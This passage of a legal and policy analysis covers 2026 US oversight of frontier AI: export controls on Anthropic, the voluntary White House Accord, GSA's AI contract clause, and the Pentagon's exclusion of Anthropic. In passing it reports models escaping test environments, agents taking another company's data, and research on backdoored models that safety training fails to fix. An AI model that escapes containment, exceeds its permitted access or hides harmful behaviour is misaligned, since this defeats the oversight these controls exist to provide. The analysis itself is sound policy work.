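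The order created classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers, and a government review period before a model's release (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to allow up to 30 days for the review. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also expressly disclaims any power to make companies get a licence or permit before they develop or distribute a model. Ten days after the order, Anthropic needed a licence. Lutnick did not legally contradict the order, because his power came from export law, but any company that had read the order could reasonably have believed that the decision to release a model was its own.

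According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), officials went through the finished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. He describes a classified threshold, confidentiality and security requirements, and protection for the companies' intellectual property. The framework is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it.

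Testing of this kind can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, which no lawsuit does. But developers can choose when and how to take part (Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*), and testers can miss things or misjudge them. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, although Anthropic says that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in all helping to test the model's safeguards before launch.

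Senator Bernie Sanders said that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants to make reporting and monitoring compulsory (King & Spalding). Both senators may underestimate the pressure on developers. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest products because of a letter. Nobody has shown that OpenAI feared the same treatment, but it probably considered the possibility. OpenAI also said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

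### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the new name leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

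Each company promised four layers of supervision, as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
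3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

The hacking clause followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had escaped their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Because the promise applies to training, it covers accidents inside a company, which export law barely addresses.

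The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

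A company must hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to check against. The standards are also the company's own. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does not define independence or require anyone to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

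### What could make the promises binding

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino notes, and sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that ignored it could still face consequences in four ways.

The government could try to sue for breach of contract. American courts normally enforce a promise only if the person who made it was to get something in return, or if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Nobody has tried a contract claim, and one would probably fail because the government promised the companies nothing in the accord and everyone involved called it voluntary.

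Anthropic's promises in June look more like a bargain. It offered the government early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious ways around their safeguards, and computing power for official tests, and Lutnick lifted the controls. In practice, keeping these promises is a condition of keeping a model on the market, because if Anthropic went back on its word, Lutnick could reimpose controls without a contract claim. He wrote in the 26 June letter, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", but he could do so by sending another letter even without that sentence.

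A deception claim is more promising. For years the FTC brought cases against companies that claimed to belong to a privacy scheme between the United States and Europe when they had never joined or had let their membership lapse. It did not matter that joining was optional. A developer that missed the 31 December deadline but kept advertising its compliance with the accord would be in much the same position.

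The FTC or a state would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. The accord helps, because the companies signed a statement that the controls and audits would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology. The states that sued OpenAI in October over its pledge of computing power for safety research are testing a similar theory, but no court has ruled on it. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the meeting that set the deadlines, so he would probably know about a breach, but he might not want to publicize the failure of the president's agreement.

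The government could also stop buying from a company that broke its commitments. In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), so they would have government business to lose. But the accord does not make that business depend on compliance. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from some of its work because of limits on how the military could use Claude, but no company appears to have lost a federal contract for breaking a safety pledge.

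Reputation is the only one of the four with much of a record, and the record is weak. In 2024 Google joined an international pledge to be open about how it tests frontier models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the pledge. Google said it had kept its commitments, and the model stayed on sale.

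### Speed against accountability

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the executive is speed. Lutnick acted three days after a release, while the states settled their suits against Meta nearly three years after filing them. Officials may also know things that judges and companies don't, such as which foreign agencies are trying to use a model and for what. The National Security Agency can test a model against attack methods that it could not describe in open court. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 shut down hospitals, a confidential letter the same week would have been much better than a public hearing in the autumn.

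Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to detect. The only detailed public account of the June evidence comes from Anthropic, and it suggests that the government overreacted. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some bills now in Congress would require approval before release.

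The government treated the companies unequally, issuing an order to Anthropic but a request to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the exploit, stayed available throughout. The difference may have been justified, since Mythos 5 was probably the most capable hacking model on the market. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and the government published nothing that would let an outsider rule out a grudge.

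Officials can use their power over export licences to ask for things unrelated to safety. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The payment did not reduce any risk from China having the chips.

A new administration can drop what the previous one arranged. President Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023. When Apple also signed in July 2024, the White House called the commitments cornerstones of responsible innovation (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024)). Less than six months later, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that built on the commitments.

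## Safety terms in government purchasing contracts

A promise in a government contract is easier to enforce than one in the White House Accord, because the government pays for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can buy from, wrote a standard clause for federal purchases of chatbots and other products built on large language models (LLMs). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Most of it protects the government's data. It contains few safety terms, and an early draft would have required sellers to remove some safeguards for government users.

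### Why a buyer can set terms

The government can set conditions on what it buys without a new regulatory statute. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that the government can choose its suppliers and terms much as a private buyer can. Congress encouraged such conditions for AI in the 2022 Advancing American AI Act, which told the White House budget office (OMB) to find a way to align AI contracts with federal guidance on AI.

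The government's power to set contract terms has limits. In 2022 and 2023, several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that purchasing law let him regulate workers' health. A developer could make a similar argument against a clause requiring outside evaluation of every model it trained, including models the government never bought.

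These terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, directly or through an intermediary. Normally only the government can enforce them, so a person injured by a model could not sue its maker for breaking a promise to the General Services Administration (GSA).

### From a budget memo to a remedy

OMB's memos bind agencies rather than companies, so their requirements reach developers only through contracts. The first of three relevant memos, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. It requires them to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of high-impact uses, according to the summary in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

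The second memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), came out the same day and covers purchasing. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services, or affects critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Because the definition depends on use rather than capability, a model that could help design a pathogen is not high-impact if the agency uses it only to summarise minutes. The memo also directs agencies to buy American AI where they can, to seek realistic tests before buying, and to forbid training on their non-public data without explicit consent. It exempts the intelligence agencies and national security systems.

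The third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It also makes agencies ask for some documents that are useful for safety, including a model or system card, in which a developer usually describes a model's training, its known risks and its test results. That request travels as follows:

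1. The agency's solicitation asks every bidder for a card. If the agency wants more, it can ask which outputs the safety filters block.
2. The contract identifies the requirement as material to eligibility and payment.
3. A reseller that wins the contract has to get the card from the developer. OMB concedes that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.
4. If the seller breaks the requirement and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

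Calling a term material also helps the government under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower can start the case. That is a much bigger threat than losing one contract. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the label alone doesn't make a term material. A seller could argue that the term wasn't material because the agency knew about the violation and kept paying.

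The memo does not specify which tests a card must report, so a card without any tests for biological risk could satisfy the request. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the terms to existing contracts only where practicable, though OMB wants them to do so before extending a contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

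### The March and June drafts

GSA set out the first draft of its AI contract clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026. After heavy criticism from industry, it published a second draft on 17 June and asked for comments (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) compare the two drafts.

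| Provision | 6 March draft | 17 June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Only the work defined in the contract or order; the ban on refusals is gone |
| Conflicting vendor policies | The clause overrides them | The same |
| Data | The government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them, limited human access, deletion at the end | The same, but the seller keeps its own earlier material |
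| Reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours; weaker guardrails within seven days | Much the same, plus known breaches of the clause within 72 hours |
| Upstream providers | The seller answers for their compliance with the whole clause | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, which the seller must pass on or have them attest to |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Sellers must "maximize" their use of US-controlled models |
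| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Sellers must ensure compliance |
| Termination for breaking those two principles | The seller pays the reasonable cost of removing the system, with no cap | The same, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and up to a cap |

The change to the licence mattered most for safety. Under the March draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its vendor's own policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining, so a model could have kept the refusals it had learned in training. The ban on refusals would have affected separate filters more. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) notes that it would have limited refusals by filters and other guardrails that exceeded legal requirements.

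The classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on the market in June is a filter of this kind. GSA's draft could have required a seller to turn off such a filter for federal users. Three months after the draft, the Commerce Department treated a gap in Anthropic's safeguards as a threat to national security. Even if federal employees are more trustworthy than anonymous customers, as GSA could have argued, anyone who stole an employee's login would also have had the unfiltered version.

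Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* likens the wording to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow the military to use its model for "all lawful purposes". GSA had dropped the wording by June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* calls the new licence much improved but warns that the clause still gives the government potentially onerous control over the system itself.

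### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final wording at the end of September as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own published regulations. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. Sellers therefore have to comply with it in new contracts, and contracting officers may add it to old ones, but GSA can change it faster than a formal rule. According to GSA (2026), such deviations can add any language that an executive order or an OMB memo requires, so a future president could put stronger safety terms into federal contracts the same way.

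The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes through it. It no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally. Its duties fall into four groups:

- **Safety.** The government can run automated tests of the model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. The seller must report any change that materially weakens guardrails within seven days.
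- **Data.** The clause limits who may handle the government's prompts and the model's answers. It also protects records that reveal how the government works.
- **Origin.** Sellers have to deal with foreign ownership and control of the models they supply.
- **Viewpoint.** The model must give priority to accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions, and the government can test it for "unsolicited ideological content".

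None of the safety duties requires a test for dangerous capabilities before release, an outside evaluation, or a report when a developer loses control of its agents. If an agency's own tests showed that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a toxin, the agency could stop using it immediately, but every other customer could keep using it. If the clause had been in force in July, it would not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents took another company's data, not the government's, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards for a test rather than in a product it sold.

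The viewpoint terms are weaker than in either draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of the June version (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. GSA settled on "reasonable efforts" and deleted most references to unbiased AI principles, though sellers must still provide documents about those principles on request.

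Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the deletion with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that officials could still call content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Her concern also applies to safety, because if it is unclear what counts as ideological, a cautious seller may remove a refusal that an official might dislike, and an official can press for the removal of a particular refusal.

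### A small firm's contract

Suppose a ten-person firm sells an agency a tool that summarises inspection reports for $400,000 a year. The tool sends each report over the internet to a frontier developer's model, which the firm uses under the developer's standard terms for $40,000 a year. The final clause expressly covers document tools like this one. Because the developer processes government data, it seems to count as a subcontractor, so the firm has to pass the clause's duties on to the developer.

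| What the firm must promise the agency | What it can check for itself |
|---|---|
| Nobody will train a model on the agency's data without consent | Whether the developer's terms forbid it, but not what the developer does |
| It will report a change that weakens guardrails within seven days | Its own changes, and any change in the model that the developer announces or that shows up in the firm's tests |
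| It will make reasonable efforts to keep factual answers accurate and admit uncertainty | The tool's instructions and a sample of its answers, but not the model's training |
| It will report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Its own violations, but the developer's only if someone tells it |
| It will provide documents on how the model was tested for bias | Only whether the developer has published them |
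| The model meets the rules on foreign control | Where the developer is incorporated, but hardly who influences it |

The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a box, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. This protects the agency, but the developer's terms still govern what the contractor can demand from the developer, because the developer never signed the federal contract. If those terms let the developer change its model without notice, the contractor must warn the agency of changes even though the developer has no duty to warn the contractor.

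GSA has softened this since March, when the seller was responsible for everything its providers did. The firm must now use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and can use their attestations and records of its own checks to prove compliance, but it is still responsible for carrying out the clause. If it told the agency that the developer had accepted the terms when it knew otherwise, it could face a False Claims Act case. If the agency terminated the contract for cause, the firm could owe removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 here if the order covered the full year.

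JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, an alert on the March draft, suggested that sellers might have to renegotiate their agreements with AI providers. A seller that spends $40,000 with its provider has little hope of renegotiating. It could instead buy through a large cloud company that has already accepted federal terms, probably at a higher price.

A firm could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. In August, PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, said it was unworkable to pass the June draft's duties on to developers of such models. The final wording seems to solve most of that problem, because a developer that only publishes weights never handles government data and so is not a subcontractor. But the firm would still have to satisfy the rules on foreign control. GSA exempted fully open models, whose code and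 training data are also public, from the requirement to pass those rules on, but not models whose weights alone are public.

This is a strange result for safety, because a small firm can avoid the hardest paperwork by choosing a model that no developer monitors for misuse and that has no filters except the ones the firm adds.

### How much leverage the government has

In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each, so it would have lost no money if an agency cancelled. In September 2026 GSA replaced that kind of deal with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use at a discount (Jamison (2026), in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Agreements with other AI companies, including Anthropic, were due to expire that month (Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Charging by use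 gives the government more leverage as its agencies use the models more, but heavier use also makes it harder for them to stop.

OpenAI does not publish its income from the public sector, but in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million over about a year. That maximum was about 1.5% of the roughly $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed. A company could refuse a contract of that size. Revenue probably understates the government's influence, though, because developers would be unlikely to sell their products for $1 unless they wanted something else, such as future contracts or a reputation that reassures banks and hospitals.

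The small firm, by contrast, may depend on one agency for most of its income. The clause therefore puts the most pressure on sellers with the least control over the model's training or testing.

Other governments have written AI purchasing terms. California asks bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell, so that the state can assess the risk before it buys. British guidance offers departments optional questions about bidders' use of AI. The European Union's model clauses for high-risk systems go further by committing a supplier to manage the system's risks, test it and document the results, but public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses. They also focus more on the system that the buyer receives, such as software for screening benefit claims, than on the frontier model it is built on.

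Government purchasing terms have changed products for other buyers before. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard. Manufacturers soon made most of their computers meet it, partly because a separate line for the government was not worth the trouble.

AI developers can make a separate government version of a product at little cost. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in June with Claude Gov, which refuses less often when it handles classified material. A developer can meet a term about filters or data storage in the government version alone. But if both versions use the same underlying model, the developer has to meet terms about weight security or pre-release testing for both. GSA's clause mostly covers the product's configuration and data. If agencies instead refused to buy any model that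 government testers had not examined before its release, the developer would need to arrange the test only once, and every other customer would also receive a tested model.

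## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

GSA dropped its ban on vendor refusals after industry objected, but the Pentagon kept a similar demand. In early 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon invoked two supply-chain security laws to shut the company out of its contracts. One federal court has since struck down the exclusion under one law, and another court has upheld it under the other.

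### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

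Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military users than for the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so the contract was the only means of enforcing those two limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

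Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it had searched commercially purchased phone-location data about Americans without a warrant. A model could combine such records to follow millions of people, far more than the few an analyst can follow. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the mass surveillance Anthropic feared.

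### The deadline and the designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work on security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the military needs a product the first would exclude as a security risk.

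Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations, each under a different statute. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written the risk assessment and was also negotiating the contract. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

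The negotiations failed, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the statutes require it.

### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in response to fears that attackers could reach military systems through the global technology industry. It passed 41 U.S.C. 4713 as part of a 2018 law that also covers civilian agencies.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
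|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | "Any person" may do the same to an information-technology product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government can exclude | A supplier's products from military national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | A supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
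| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials, make written findings and explain them to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, then make written findings; in urgent cases notice can come afterwards |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws require written findings that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets the Secretary of War stop a contractor from buying Claude for its own unrelated business.

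### How the government narrowed its claims in court

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the designations he signed. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* records how Justice Department lawyers described the effect of the section 3252 designation in March:

| A defence contractor's use of Claude | Hegseth's announcement | Justice Department's position |
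|---|---|---|
| Work for civilian customers or other agencies | Banned | Allowed |
| Writing software for a military system under a general licence | Banned | Allowed, unless the Pentagon separately forbids it |
| Work on a national security system with Anthropic as a formal subcontractor | Banned | Banned |

The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order the wider boycott, but would not agree to an injunction against it. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns, and one partner to replace Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

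Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and the D.C. Circuit quoted him in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The statements are compatible because Amodei was describing the designation as he read it, while the revenue estimate assumed that the wider bans also took effect.

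The government also abandoned its most alarming security claim, Michael's warning in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests any replacement first. The government did not dispute this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

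That fear is reasonable in principle. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers deliberately trained models with hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training failed to remove it, so testing could miss something similar. But any developer could hide a flaw this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

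### The California rulings and the April refusal

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and both social-media directives. GSA restored Anthropic's products to its systems a week later. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but it thought Anthropic's challenge was substantial enough to hear quickly. Other agencies could therefore use Claude again while the Pentagon kept it out of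 military contracts.

Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and Lin found that it could not. Michael's memo had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and his friendly email the day after the designation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

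Lin also held that section 3252 targets covert attacks, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, had written it instead. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered less intrusive measures, and Anthropic had received no proper notice before the government acted. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

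Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

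Anthropic had argued that the statute covers only people with hostile intentions, but Katsas disagreed. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, criticizes the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). According to CCIA, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task can be a supply-chain risk even if its reasons are good.

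Katsas found ample evidence of such a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. In one refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Katsas could uphold the decision on thin evidence because courts defer heavily to the executive branch on national security.

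Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and still won a Pentagon contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when Amodei refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause.

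This shows that Anthropic's earlier advocacy had not provoked the Pentagon, but it does not explain why Hegseth acted in February. Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same public statement, so the timing does not show whether Hegseth was reacting to the refusal or the criticism. Katsas also said the negotiations had broken down, although Michael was still sending draft terms on 4 March.

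On due process, the majority accepted that the Pentagon could notify Anthropic promptly after excluding it and then let it contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She did not decide the First Amendment question because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act.

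Both readings have support in the text. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions, which favours Henderson's reading. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which suggests it meant to cover more. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

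The courts' First Amendment rulings conflict because the courts attribute the same events to different motives, but their readings of the two statutes do not directly conflict because the statutes differ. For now, the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a prediction. The court had apparently not answered the request by early December.

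### Who should decide

The government's central argument is that elected officials, not an unelected company like Anthropic, decide how the military may lawfully use its equipment, and that voters can remove those officials if they decide badly. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. Swingle added that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

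Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the appeals court that it was not trying to force the Pentagon to do business with it. It argues instead that the government punished it for its public statements and for refusing to allow uses it considers unsafe. Its lawyer said at the May hearing that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

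The government's argument is a very good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a designation. The best additional reason for a designation is that the military buys many systems through large contractors, which could build Claude into their products. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with that problem. But Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo, and the Pentagon could have banned Claude in the relevant contracts.

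Congress could settle the limits for every supplier by passing a law on autonomous weapons or on surveillance with purchased data. Without such a law, the limits depend on the terms each company will accept and how much the Pentagon wants its model.

### What rivals accepted

Anthropic's competitors accepted broader terms. xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Hegseth's post. The parts it published allow all lawful purposes, but bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

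In April Google reportedly agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Under the reported contract terms, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions.

OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters. Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was criticising a competitor that had just taken the business his company lost. Filters can restrain a user more reliably than a contract because they work without anyone reporting a breach. But under the majority's reading of section 4713, a filter that blocks a lawful military request could "deny" the product's function as Claude's training does, so OpenAI's remaining protection could become grounds for excluding it.

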